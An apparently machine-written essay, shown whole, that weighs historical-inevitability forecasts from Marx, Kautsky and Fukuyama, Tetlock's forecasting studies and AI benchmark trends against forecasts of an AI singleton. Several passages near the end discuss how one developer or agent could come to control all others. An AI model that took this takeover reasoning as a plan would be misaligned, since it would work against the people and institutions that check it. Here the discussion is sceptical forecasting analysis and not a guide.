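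By 1 April 1933, Hitler was chancellor and the police had arrested thousands of Communists. That day the Communist International declared that the Nazi dictatorship was speeding up Germany's progress towards revolution because it destroyed workers' illusions about democracy. The claim may have been sincere, but it was also convenient for the officials who had told the KPD what to do.

The KPD had other reasons for hating the SPD. An SPD-led government had used the troops who murdered Luxemburg in 1919, and police under an SPD chief killed about thirty people in Berlin in May 1929. The two parties also increasingly recruited from different groups, since most Communists were unemployed and more of the Social Democrats still had jobs. The KPD generally followed orders from Moscow, which had its own interests. An alliance might not have stopped Hitler anyway, because the two parties never had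 a majority between them in these years and many Social Democrats did not want to work with the KPD.

Leon Trotsky, by then in exile, quoted Remmele's speech to attack it. He urged the KPD to form a united front with the SPD at once, and warned that the Nazis would crush the workers if they came to power. Trotsky was as convinced as Remmele that capitalism was doomed. Remmele's policy was so reckless because he also believed that a defeat on the way could not matter much, since events would soon correct it.

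### Historical necessity in the Soviet Union

Between 1930 and 1933 the Soviet government forced peasants into collective farms and took their grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery. Most estimates of the deaths in the resulting famine fall between five and nine million. Lev Kopelev searched Ukrainian villages for hidden grain as a young activist. He later wrote in *The Education of a True Believer* that he had told himself not to give in to pity, because he and his comrades were "realizing historical necessity".

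Kopelev published this memoir decades later, after he had broken with communism. He was accusing himself and had nothing to gain from it, but he may have remembered his reasons as more philosophical than they were. His account fits the official doctrine of the 1930s. In a 1938 chapter of the party's official history, Stalin wrote that the party should base its practical work on the laws of social development and not on "universal morals".

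The leaders' decision to collectivize is harder to trace to the doctrine. In February 1931 Stalin told factory managers that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten years or be crushed. He was describing a race the Soviet Union could lose, which is almost the opposite of an inevitable victory. Governments with no theory of history have also starved peasants to supply armies and cities. The documents therefore support only the conclusion that belief in historical necessity helped people like Kopelev carry out the policy and helped the party defend it. Fear of defeat may have contributed more to the decision itself.

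### How the forecasts turned out

Marx's forecast about wages varies from passage to passage. In the chapter on accumulation, he allowed that wages could rise, but only within limits that left the system secure, comparing such a rise to loosening a golden chain. The SPD told its members to expect "increase of misery". The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% from 1780 to 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, by his estimates, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

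Marx and Engels were right about the decades they grew up in, when workers were getting a shrinking share of what they produced. The trend reversed at about the time they wrote the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), and British workers then gained both in absolute terms and relative to output. These gains count against the forecast of growing misery and the weaker forecast that workers would fall further behind, but not against Marx's claim that higher wages would leave the system intact.

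The Erfurt Programme's prediction of polarisation was half right. Most people in every industrial country did end up working for wages, but they included clerks, technicians and managers as well as factory workers, and they did not form a single political camp. Even in January 1919, just after the revolution and with women voting for the first time, the SPD and a more radical breakaway party together won only 45.5% of the German vote.

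Engels wrongly predicted when the next European revolution would come. He had noticed that revolutions came in 1815, 1830, 1848 and 1870, roughly fifteen years apart, and in 1885 he concluded that the next was due around 1890. Kautsky recalled in *The Road to Power* that there was only a brief political upheaval, and that almost two decades later no actual revolution had come "at least in Europe proper". Engels had based his forecast on only three intervals, and they were getting longer, at 15, 18 and 22 years.

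Marxist revolutions succeeded in Russia in 1917 and China in 1949, where the great majority of people lived in the countryside. East Germany and Czechoslovakia were industrial, but they owed their Communist governments largely to Soviet power. In December 1917, the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci welcomed the Russian revolution as a "revolution against *Capital*", meaning Marx's book, which Russian Marxists had read as proof that their country must first go through a long period of capitalism.

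Centralisation is the forecast that matters most for AI, and Marx was right about the direction for a long time. Giant companies came to dominate steel, oil, chemicals and railways. But none came close to owning a whole national economy, and some of the largest shrank. The American government broke Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911. The steel trust that Hilferding wrote about made roughly two thirds of America's steel when it began in 1901, then lost ground to competitors for decades. Marx, Hilferding and Lenin all expected a revolution to interrupt the process, but in the richest countries mostly courts, unions and voters interfered instead.

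The Soviet Union came close to Marx's limit by the late 1930s, when the state controlled nearly all of the country's industry. Lenin had hoped for much the same in *The State and Revolution*, where he wrote that the whole of society would become "a single office and a single factory". This happened because a party seized power and took over the firms, not because competition between capitalists had already combined them.

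Kautsky's ultra-imperialism, which he called only "not impossible", has held up best of these forecasts. Jacobin's *Kautsky Was Wrong. Then He Was Right* (2026) argues that the post-war order closely resembled what he described. The main capitalist powers have not fought one another since 1945, and they have built alliances and common markets. They did not give up the arms race, though, because they were competing with the Soviet Union, a rival Kautsky could not have foreseen. They also kept their own armies and the right to leave, so their alliance is nothing like a singleton.

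### Popper's charge and Marx's letters

In a 1953 lecture, which he included in *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper argued that Marx's theory had once been scientific because it made testable predictions, for instance about the character of the coming revolution, and that events had refuted them. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed. This made the theory irrefutable and therefore, Popper thought, no longer scientific.

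The charge that Marxism was both refuted and irrefutable concerns two versions of the theory. The early version made risky predictions, while the later one fitted whatever happened. The Communist International's statement of April 1933 is a good example of the later version. If a strong labour movement and its destruction are both progress towards revolution, no event can count against the forecast.

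Scientists also revise theories that fail, and are often right to. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws, guessed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who had been a Communist in Hungary, restated Popper's charge to allow for such revisions in his 1973 lecture *Science and Pseudoscience*. He argued that Marxists had explained their failures only afterwards, and that their revisions never led them to predict a surprising new fact. Before 1929, the Communist International did expect a crisis, so his criticism is a little harsh. But it had been expecting capitalism's final crisis for ten years, and it was wrong about where this one would lead.

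Marx's defenders can reply that he never held the universal theory his followers had to rescue. In 1877 he drafted a letter to a Russian journal criticizing a reviewer for wanting to turn his sketch of how capitalism arose in Western Europe into a theory of the path every people is fated to follow. He gave the example of ancient Rome, where peasants also lost their land but became an idle mob rather than wage workers. In 1881 the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich asked him whether Russia's village communes were bound to disappear. Marx answered that he had expressly limited the "historical inevitability" of the process he had described to Western Europe, and that the commune might become the starting point for Russia's renewal.

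These letters are strong evidence that Marx did not believe in one law for all countries. But in them he did not retract the claim that Western Europe must end in socialism, and the forecast failed most clearly there. The letters were also published too late to change what the parties did. The first, which Marx never sent, appeared only after his death, and the second did not appear until the 1920s. The German party acted on *Capital* and the *Manifesto*, where Marx and Engels had called the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the workers "equally inevitable".

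### Whether an outcome can be both inevitable and chosen

Critics of Marxism have long asked why anyone should fight for socialism if it is bound to come. G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who restated Marx's theory of history in rigorous terms, answered in *Historical Inevitability and Human Agency in Marxism* (1986). He argued that Marxists think socialism will come because of what people, being rational, will predictably choose to do, not regardless of what they do.

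If a fire breaks out in a theatre with plenty of exits, for example, the audience will almost certainly leave. They still have to walk out for this to happen. Their decisions make the outcome certain, and each of them decides freely in the ordinary sense of doing what they want for a good reason.

Cohen's argument removes the supposed contradiction between inevitability and action, but it doesn't explain why an individual worker would take part. Everyone who walks out of the theatre saves their own life, whereas a worker gets the benefits of socialism whether or not they join a dangerous uprising. A worker who is certain that enough others will fight therefore has a reason to stay at home, and if everyone reasons this way, the uprising never happens. Marxists can answer that each extra person makes victory quicker and less bloody, or that people fight out of loyalty, but then the forecast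 depends on how much workers care about these things.

The forecaster must also know what options people will have, because a forecast that gets those options wrong may fail even if people act rationally. Workers in 1891 might well have chosen revolution over ever-growing misery, but their grandchildren could choose pensions, unemployment insurance and strong unions. Economists in the 1930s worked out how government spending could soften a slump, and Popper thought nobody could predict discoveries of that sort.

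Isaiah Berlin objected to theories of inevitability on moral grounds. In *Historical Inevitability*, a lecture he gave in 1953 and published in 1954, he argued that if causes beyond people's control determine everything they do, it makes no sense to praise or blame them for it. He claimed that nobody really thinks or talks as if determinism were true, though he did not claim to have disproved it. He also claimed that historians and politicians who appeal to vast impersonal forces are giving people an excuse for what they do.

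Cohen and Berlin disagree less directly than they seem to. Berlin attacked the view that causes settle every choice in advance, while Cohen defended the view that a general outcome is certain because many people will choose it, even if any one of them could choose otherwise. Many philosophers since David Hume would also reject Berlin's argument outright, because they hold that people are responsible for what they do on purpose even if their purposes have causes.

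Kopelev's case shows that a forecast of inevitability can fail as an excuse even if it is true. If collective farming really had been inevitable, it would not follow that the activists had to take a particular family's last sack of grain, or do so that winter. An inevitable end leaves open who suffers on the way and how much, so people remain responsible for the means they choose. Still, Berlin's account of how people excuse themselves fits Kopelev's confession almost exactly, and Cohen's argument cannot stop anyone from misusing a forecast this way.

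Cohen later stopped believing that equality was historically inevitable. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he observed that Marxists had spent little time asking what equality required or why it was right, because they thought it would come about anyway.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who expect AI to end in a singleton often start where Marx did, with the advantages of scale. A developer with more computers and customers can build better systems, win more customers, and buy out or outlast its rivals. The history of Marx's forecast suggests that such a mechanism can be real and operate for decades without ever reaching its limit. The forces that stopped it were already visible in Marx's time, and he listed some of them himself, but his followers treated them only as delays.

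Kautsky saw no need to plan for the revolution, and Remmele thought a Nazi government would be brief. A government that believes AI must end in one agent could make similar mistakes. It could fail to plan for a world with several powers, or accept a disaster as a step towards the inevitable outcome. It might also neglect Cohen's question, giving little thought to what a good singleton would be like.

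The differences between Marxist forecasts and forecasts of an AI singleton matter as much as the similarities. Marxists had a text they treated as sacred, millions of members and, after 1917, a state that punished people who doubted the forecast. Those who predict an AI singleton have no comparable organization. Bostrom gives only a probability, and the SPD's errors are not evidence against a probability estimate. Many AI forecasts also concern the next few decades and depend on technical steps that people can check along the way, so forecasters would find it harder to keep postponing the date.

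Another difference makes the AI forecast more plausible than Marx's. Nineteenth-century owners could not run their factories without workers, who could strike, organize and eventually outvote them. That is a large part of why centralization led to unions and welfare states instead of a single master. A developer whose machines did most of the work, including research and security, would have much less to fear from a strike. Rival developers and governments could still hold it back, but workers, who were one of the main checks on consolidation in Marx's time, might no longer be able to.

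## How the end-of-history thesis guided policy and what became of it

In 1989, as Communist rule in Eastern Europe began to collapse, Francis Fukuyama argued that Marx was right to think history had an endpoint but wrong about what it was. Fukuyama had been an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and had just become deputy director of the State Department's policy planning staff.

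### What Fukuyama claimed

According to *On the road to Utopia?* (Keane, 1999), Fukuyama read a speech in 1988 in which the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev equated socialism with competition. Fukuyama telephoned a friend to say that if this was true, they had reached the end of history. He developed the idea in a Chicago lecture, *Have We Reached the End of History?* (Fukuyama, 1989), which the Washington journal *The National Interest* published in the summer of 1989.

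In his essay *End of History* (1989), Fukuyama suggested that the world might be witnessing "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution". He meant that liberal democracy had no serious rival left as an ideal, not that events would stop. He expected more terrorism, ethnic violence and wars of national liberation, and he thought Russia and China were unlikely to become liberal societies in the foreseeable future. His thesis did not require every country to become a liberal democracy, only that the others stop claiming to represent a higher form of society.

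Fukuyama took the idea from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, as interpreted by Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré who lectured in Paris in the 1930s. When Napoleon defeated Prussia at the Battle of Jena in 1806, Hegel saw a victory for the French Revolution's ideals of liberty and equality. Kojève concluded that history had ended at Jena. People still had to abolish slavery and extend the vote to workers, women and racial minorities, but he thought nobody could improve on the principles. Kojève called the result the "universal homogeneous state", which protects everyone's freedom by law and governs only by consent. According to Fukuyama, Kojève found this state in the prosperous countries of post-war Western Europe. He thought philosophers had no work left to do, so he gave up teaching and became an official of the European Economic Community.

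Kojève held that the two world wars only spread the principles of 1806 to more places and made the advanced countries apply them more fully. If two world wars count as progress towards the end of history, it is hard to think of an event that would count against the thesis. The Communist International interpreted Hitler's dictatorship in much the same way.

Fukuyama (1992), in *The End of History and the Last Man*, gave two reasons to think that history would eventually lead most of humanity to liberal democracy. The first is modern science, which gives history a direction because knowledge accumulates. Science gives countries military advantages, so any state that wants to stay independent has to modernize, and it offers every country the same possibilities for production. Countries that modernize therefore grow more alike, with central governments, cities, mass education and, he thought,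 capitalism. But he admitted that science could not explain democracy, since Bismarck's Germany and modern Singapore combined advanced capitalism with authoritarian government.

Fukuyama's other reason is what Hegel called the struggle for recognition. People want others to acknowledge their worth, and Fukuyama used Plato's word *thymos* for the part of the soul that demands this. Aristocratic societies eventually fail because they satisfy neither master nor slave. The master gets little satisfaction from the respect of someone he does not regard as fully human, and the slave gets no respect at all. In a liberal democracy, citizens recognize one another as equals, and the state recognizes all of them by granting rights. Fukuyama followed Hegel in thinking that equal recognition satisfies the desire that had driven history, which would leave no better arrangement to find.

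This may explain why liberal democracy appeals to people, but it does not prove that nothing better will come along. In the 1989 essay, Fukuyama argued by elimination. Fascism had died in the Second World War and communism was dying. Islamic government had little appeal for non-Muslims, and most nationalists wanted independence more than a new way of organizing society. Such an argument covers only the rivals somebody has already thought of. Fukuyama conceded that he could not rule out "the sudden appearance of new ideologies", and a new political idea is as hard to foresee as an invention.

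### Three American policies

*Francis Fukuyama and History's End* (2026) explains that the thesis appeared when Americans were looking for a new framework to replace the Cold War. The New Yorker's *Francis Fukuyama Postpones the End of History* (2018) says Fukuyama's essay "turned the foreign-policy world on its ear", but this doesn't show that the essay changed what governments did.

In September 1993, Bill Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, announced a doctrine of "enlargement." The United States had tried to contain communism for more than forty years. Lake proposed that it now enlarge the world's community of market democracies by strengthening existing ones, helping new ones and encouraging hostile states to liberalize. He said in the same speech that the world had not reached the end of history, though his doctrine sounds like a plan for getting there. The administration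 wanted more democracies for a separate reason, the theory that democracies rarely fight each other. That theory goes back to Immanuel Kant and could be true even if history had no direction.

In January 1997 Clinton told reporters that greater liberty in China was inevitable, just as the Berlin Wall had eventually fallen. In March 2000 he urged Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations as it prepared to join the World Trade Organization. He predicted that greater economic freedom would lead Chinese people to demand more say in their government, and joked that controlling the internet would be like nailing jelly to a wall. But he was more careful this time, and said that membership did not guarantee political reform and would only make China face that choice sooner.

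Fukuyama had made a similar forecast in 1989. More than 20,000 Chinese students, most of them children of the elite, were then at Western universities, and he found it hard to believe that they would go home content for China to be the only Asian country untouched by democracy. But Clinton would have had good reasons to support the trade deal even if Fukuyama had never written about China. The United States had granted China normal trade terms every year since 1980, starting well before Fukuyama's essay. American exporters wanted access to the Chinese market, and China was likely to join the WTO whatever Congress decided.

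Clinton's cautious version was a conditional forecast, and the condition was met. China joined the WTO in December 2001 and its trade grew enormously, but the reform he had forecast did not follow. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* gave China 9 points out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. A defender can still say that reform is just late, because Clinton set no date.

George W. Bush came closest to Fukuyama's language in his introduction to the National Security Strategy of September 2002, six months before the invasion of Iraq. He wrote that the twentieth century had left "a single sustainable model for national success", which was freedom, democracy and free enterprise. Shortly before the war he predicted that a free Iraq would inspire other countries in the region. But his main public argument for the war was that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction,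 and a government that believed this could have invaded without any theory of history.

Ideas about history may have had more effect on the planning. Fukuyama wrote in *After Neoconservatism* (2006) that the war's supporters seemed to think of democracy as "a kind of default condition" to which societies return once somebody removes the dictator. He cited the journalist George Packer's report that the Pentagon planned to cut American forces to about 25,000 by the end of the summer after the invasion. Someone who expects democracy to appear by itself has little reason to plan for building it, just as the German Social Democrats made no plan for the revolution they expected. But Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld also wanted to show that a small, fast army could win wars, which would explain the same troop numbers.

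Fukuyama blamed the optimism on how the Cold War ended. Neoconservatives, who wanted to use American power to promote democracy, had watched Communist governments fall within a couple of years and expected other dictatorships to collapse as easily. If he is right, their mistake came more from the events of 1989 than from his essay about them. Carnegie Endowment's *The End of Neoconservatism* (2006) blames the power that the neoconservatives' network held inside the Bush administration.

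The thesis probably did not cause any of these policies, though it made their language more familiar and may have made their risks look smaller. Speeches are weak evidence of its influence, because politicians choose arguments they think will persuade. To show a larger influence, historians would need to find private papers in which officials relied on the forecast when choosing between options.

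### The complaint about Leninism

Fukuyama complained in 2006 that people had misread him. He called *The End of History* "a kind of Marxist argument" for a long process of social evolution that ends in liberal democracy. In his view, people everywhere want to live in modern, prosperous societies, and once they do, they tend to demand political participation. He thought neoconservatives such as William Kristol and Robert Kagan were Leninists because they believed power and will could push history along.

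He borrowed the comparison from the political scientist Ken Jowitt. In a passage quoted in the journal Azure, Jowitt wrote that the Bush administration found Fukuyama's timetable "too laissez-faire" and had concluded that history needed "deliberate organization, leadership, and direction". Bush's second inaugural address, in January 2005, supports this reading. Bush said he was confident that freedom would triumph, though not because history "runs on the wheels of inevitability". He thought human choices move events, and also that history has "a visible direction". Someone who believes both has a reason to use force, because the outcome seems certain and only its timing seems to depend on what people do.

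Fukuyama's complaint represents his argument fairly, but his wording gave readers some reason to take it as a promise. In 1989, he wrote that political liberalism was following economic liberalism in Asia "with seeming inevitability", and that China would "inevitably" face mounting pressure for political change.

He was also slow to object to the war. He had signed a public letter calling for Saddam's removal, and he broke with the neoconservatives only in 2004, as he told Prospect (2026) in an interview about his memoir. In the memoir, he writes that he had known the invasion would probably have huge unintended consequences, but that a "mental block" stopped him from concluding that his friends were wrong. Even Fukuyama, who believed the historical process was slow, did not speak out in time against trying to speed it up.

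### The record up to 2026

Two organizations publish the best-known yearly figures on democracy. V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg, combines the judgments of thousands of experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) used its data to count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Freedom House, an American organization, reported that global freedom fell in 2025 for the twentieth year in a row, declining in 54 countries and improving in 35.

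The table adds population figures from Freedom House's press release *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) and the share of countries in its top category from Richter's *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground* (2026). Liberal democracies are countries with free elections and strong courts, legislatures and civil liberties.

| Measure | Earlier figure | 2025 | Source |
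|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 36 in 1975, 95 in 2016 | 87 | Nord and colleagues |
| Autocracies | 82 in 2004 | 92 | Nord and colleagues |
| Liberal democracies | 45 in 2009 | 31 | Nord and colleagues |
| People in democracies | 50% in 2005 | 26% | Nord and colleagues |
| People in liberal democracies | 17% in 2005 | 7% | Nord and colleagues |
| People in "Free" countries | 46% two decades earlier | 21% | Freedom House |
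| Countries rated "Free" | About 45% in 2005 | About 45% | Richter |

The last two rows seem to conflict, and India explains most of the difference. Freedom House downgraded it from Free to Partly Free in 2020. India is one of 195 countries but has about 18% of the world's people, so it accounts for roughly 18 of the 25 percentage points. V-Dem's experts classify India as an autocracy. Our World in Data, which uses V-Dem's classification, estimates that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people account for most of that fall.

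Whether the world is more democratic than when Fukuyama wrote depends on how researchers weight countries. Nord and colleagues find that the average level of democracy is back to its 1995 level if every country counts equally, its 1989 level (the year of the essay) if countries are weighted by territory, and its 1978 level if they are weighted by population. If they are weighted by the size of their economies, the average is at its lowest for more than fifty years. Nord and colleagues also warn that some countries are close to the line between democracy and autocracy, so the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95.

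The figures refute the popular version of the thesis, that one country after another would soon become a liberal democracy. The best test is the group of countries that Freedom House rated Partly Free in 2005, since they could most easily have gone either way. Nine have since become Free and 19 Not Free. If each of these 28 countries had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of nine or fewer rising would have been about 4%. This calculation is rough because countries influence one another, but it doesn't support the idea of a general tendency towards freedom over these twenty years.

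The claim that most people will eventually live in liberal democracies is much harder to refute. There are still more than twice as many democracies as in 1975, and Fukuyama never said that progress would be steady. But the share of people living in democracies has fallen from half in 2005 to about a quarter now, which should lower his supporters' confidence.

The decline of rich democracies is a more awkward problem for Fukuyama, because he thought that liberal democracy was arguably free of fundamental internal contradictions and that prosperity helped to stabilize it. For the first time in over fifty years, Nord and colleagues no longer classify the United States as a liberal democracy. By their measure, the legislature's power to restrain the president fell by a third in 2025 alone. Freedom House lowered the American score from 93 in 2005 to 81 in 2025 but still rates the country Free.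 It finds that 76 of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005 have stayed Free since, which is good evidence that established democracies usually last.

None of this directly tests the claim about ideals. Rustin insisted in an early review, *No Exit from Capitalism*, that critics should examine the theory itself as well as count democracies. The type of autocracy offers some indirect evidence. According to Nord and colleagues, 46% of the world's people live in electoral autocracies, where rulers hold elections that are not free and fair. Those rulers seem to think they need votes to look legitimate, as Fukuyama would expect. But the number of closed autocracies, whose rulers do without even such elections, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025.

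Some of the essay's more specific forecasts have failed. Fukuyama thought that Hitler's defeat had thoroughly discredited territorial conquest, and that the large states capable of starting major wars seemed to be leaving history behind. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Fukuyama had, however, warned that ultranationalists might come to power in Moscow.

Fukuyama has given up parts of the thesis. The Nation's *Getting to Denmark* reports that after the financial crisis he had become less enthusiastic about free markets, but still refused to accept that democracy's setbacks showed its appeal was limited. In 2026 he told Prospect that the end of history might be "a sort of cyclical thing", in which people who have never lived under a dictatorship stop valuing liberal democracy, try something else, learn how bad it is and come back.

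This explanation suits Poland, which Fukuyama gives as an example, better than the United States, where no living generation remembers a home-grown dictatorship. The V-Dem figures support it only in part. Of the 18 countries becoming more democratic, ten are recovering from a recent decline, but of the 44 becoming less democratic, 20 are undoing a recent improvement, so reversals happen in both directions. Liberal government is also not an absorbing state if people keep leaving it, and the share of time countries spend under it would depend on how long each phase lasts. Fukuyama expects people to learn quickly from illiberal rule, but an autocrat may be able to stop them from acting on what they learn.

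### Why history could not end while science continued

Fukuyama made his most important concession, which did not concern the number of democracies, in "Second Thoughts", a 1999 article for the essay's tenth anniversary. The Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again* covered the article and several replies. The political scientist Harvey Mansfield, in The National Interest's *Response to Francis Fukuyama’s ‘Second Thoughts’* (1999), called the original essay an "overinterpretation of the fall of communism". The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb wrote in *Responses to Fukuyama* (Mansfield, Wilson and colleagues, 1999) that political scientists can see abstract processes beneath history, whereas historians see only its messy and unpredictable facts.

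Fukuyama thought he could answer most of his critics, but he accepted one objection, that history cannot end unless science does, and he repeated it in his 2002 book *Our Posthuman Future*.

Fukuyama had argued in 1992 that science moved history forward and human nature determined where it would stop. Liberal democracy was final only if it satisfied a desire for recognition that people would always have, and science might change that desire. Drugs such as Prozac might give people self-esteem without other people's respect. Genetic engineering might make some people so much more capable than others that citizens could no longer sincerely recognize one another as equals. Liberal democracy might therefore not suit future generations altered in these ways.

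This is very close to Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge. Fukuyama could forecast a direction without knowing what scientists would discover, because countries that adopt useful discoveries tend to gain an advantage over others. But he could not forecast a stopping place in the same way, because that depends on what the discoveries do. A discovery could change the stopping place even without changing human nature. If better surveillance made opponents easy to detect, for example, a dictatorship might survive indefinitely even though its subjects still wanted recognition as much as ever.

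In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama recommended that governments regulate biotechnology to protect human nature. Regulation might preserve liberal democracy, but democracy's survival would then depend on political decisions that people could get wrong or reverse.

### A forecast without a party

Historians can trace a Marxist forecast's influence on a particular vote or order because Marxist parties had programmes, congresses and millions of members. Fukuyama had only readers, so officials could use his conclusion without adopting his theory, and no organization had to defend the theory when events went badly. Bernstein, by contrast, could present his income figures to a party that had committed itself to a forecast and had to answer him.

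Fukuyama's essay was titled "The End of History?", with a question mark, and its best-known sentence said only that the end of history "may" have come. The book's title dropped the question mark, and many people knew only the phrase. Bostrom's judgment that the singleton hypothesis is "more likely true than not" could lose its qualification in the same way. Fukuyama now worries about the effect of false certainty on his own side. He told Prospect that people will not mobilize against populist nationalism if they think its victory is inevitable.

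The thesis also had no deadline. Engels expected a revolution around 1890, and within a few years his followers could see that he was wrong. Kojève dated the end of history to 1806 and Fukuyama to about 1989, but both meant that an argument about ideals was over, a claim that no election or coup could disprove. If Fukuyama had predicted that most people would live in liberal democracies by 2050, the current figure of 7% would be a clear sign that he was likely to be wrong. A singleton is easier to recognize than the end of an argument, because people could check whether any independent power could still defy it. But Bostrom gives no date either, so another century without a singleton would not disprove his forecast.

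## Scored forecasts and current data on AI developers

Popper's arguments give good reasons to doubt anyone who is certain how history will go, but they can't show how accurate an expert's probabilities are. Checking that requires recording the probabilities and comparing them with what happens. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts with deadlines.

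### What Tetlock found in 2005

Tetlock reported his results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), he gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on topics such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war. In a typical question, an expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or strengthening it at the next election. Tetlock checked whether events the experts called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time, and whether the experts gave higher odds to events that happened than to those that didn't.

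According to Collins's summary in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts, most of whom had doctorates, barely beat equal-odds guessing, which gives each of the three outcomes a one-third chance. They did no better inside their own fields than outside them. A simple rule assuming that the recent past would continue beat them, and statistical models beat them by much more. But they easily outperformed Berkeley undergraduates, so their knowledge did help. The format also favored equal-odds guessing, because the questions were hard and none offered an implausible option.

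Tetlock borrowed two labels from Isaiah Berlin: "hedgehogs" for people who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes" for people who combine many small ones. The foxes forecast better, partly because they were more willing to change their minds. When events surprised them, they revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for the hedgehogs.

Some hedgehogs replied that the questions covered too short a time. They said irreversible trends made the long-run shape of the world clear, even if particular events were not. Vinge defended the singularity the same way, and anyone who makes an endpoint claim can use this defence. Collins answers that the hedgehogs believed in incompatible trends, so only a few of them could be right. That is a good reason to distrust a hedgehog chosen at random, but it doesn't show that all of them were wrong.

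Tetlock's 2005 data could not settle the matter because, as Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* points out, his "long-term" forecasts mostly looked three to five years ahead. Accuracy fell towards chance over that span, but by less than people often claim.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, also searched for older forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found that many were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected automation to advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but didn't say what would count as one. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 was easy to check and close to the actual figure of about 370.

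In another experiment, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When he split the same question into detailed scenarios, the probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for the foxes. Someone who reads ten vivid accounts of how one AI could take over may therefore come to think that outcome more likely without having learned anything new. Ten accounts of how the world could stay multipolar might have the opposite effect.

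### Bombs and borders over 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, the last of which came due in 2022. The forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and how likely various borders were to change. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Some were specialists in the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

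They scored each forecast with the Brier formula,

(f − x)²,

where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25, and lower scores are better. The baseline in the table is a rule that gives every case the average frequency of change for that period.

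| Question and horizon | Baseline | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses the frequency of border changes through 2022, which nobody could have known in 1997. Even so, the nuclear specialists' error over 25 years was half the baseline's. Both groups also beat the baseline on borders, where the specialists did no better than the non-specialists.

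In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues measured how well people could tell the countries that went nuclear from those that didn't. If you pick one country of each kind at random, the specialists had given the one that went nuclear higher odds about 98% of the time in five-year forecasts and 97% in 25-year forecasts. For borders, the figure fell from 86% to 75%. The researchers project that border forecasts beyond about 50 years will be no better than answering 50% to every question.

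So some people can forecast some political events a generation ahead, and it is a mistake to read Popper as denying this. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested a reason for the difference between forecasts about nuclear weapons and forecasts about borders. The things a country needs to build a bomb are well known, including technology, money and a motive, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Building more capable AI looks more like the first case, since developers know that they need chips, electricity and data. One agent gaining control of all the others looks more like the second, because it could happen through a purchase, a law, a theft, a war or a treaty.

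Another commentator, Etel Solingen, thought the generalists had reasoned from something like a law: because states have no protector they can fully rely on, any state that has dangerous neighbours and can afford a bomb will eventually build one. On average, the generalists gave Saudi Arabia a 14% chance of building a bomb within 25 years and Japan 10%, while the specialists gave them 6% and 5%. Neither country built one. The specialists seem to have paid more attention to sanctions and domestic politics, which this law left out. The argument that competition must leave only one AI developer has the same form and may leave out similar factors.

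The study has serious limits, most of which Tetlock and colleagues point out. They chose questions about slow changes to give the forecasters a chance. The participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The scores also depend on a single course of history, and would have been different if Iran had declared that it had a nuclear bomb, an outcome to which the specialists gave a 52% chance.

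The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The specialists said 5% and the generalists said 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but a single nuclear war in that decade would have reversed the ranking. A singleton would likewise be new and enormous, and a forecaster with an excellent record on ordinary questions could be badly wrong about it. The two groups gave almost the same chance of nuclear war within 100 years, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had forecast better did not help anyone choose between them.

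### The best evidence against Popper

AI capability has followed measurable trends for years. The research organization Epoch AI tracks it with an index that combines many tests, because models typically reach the top score on any single test within one to three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which uses no information about when a model was released or how much computing power went into it. The best scores still rise in a nearly straight line over time, so this trend is a finding about AI rather than a product of the method.

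According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, and its GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167.

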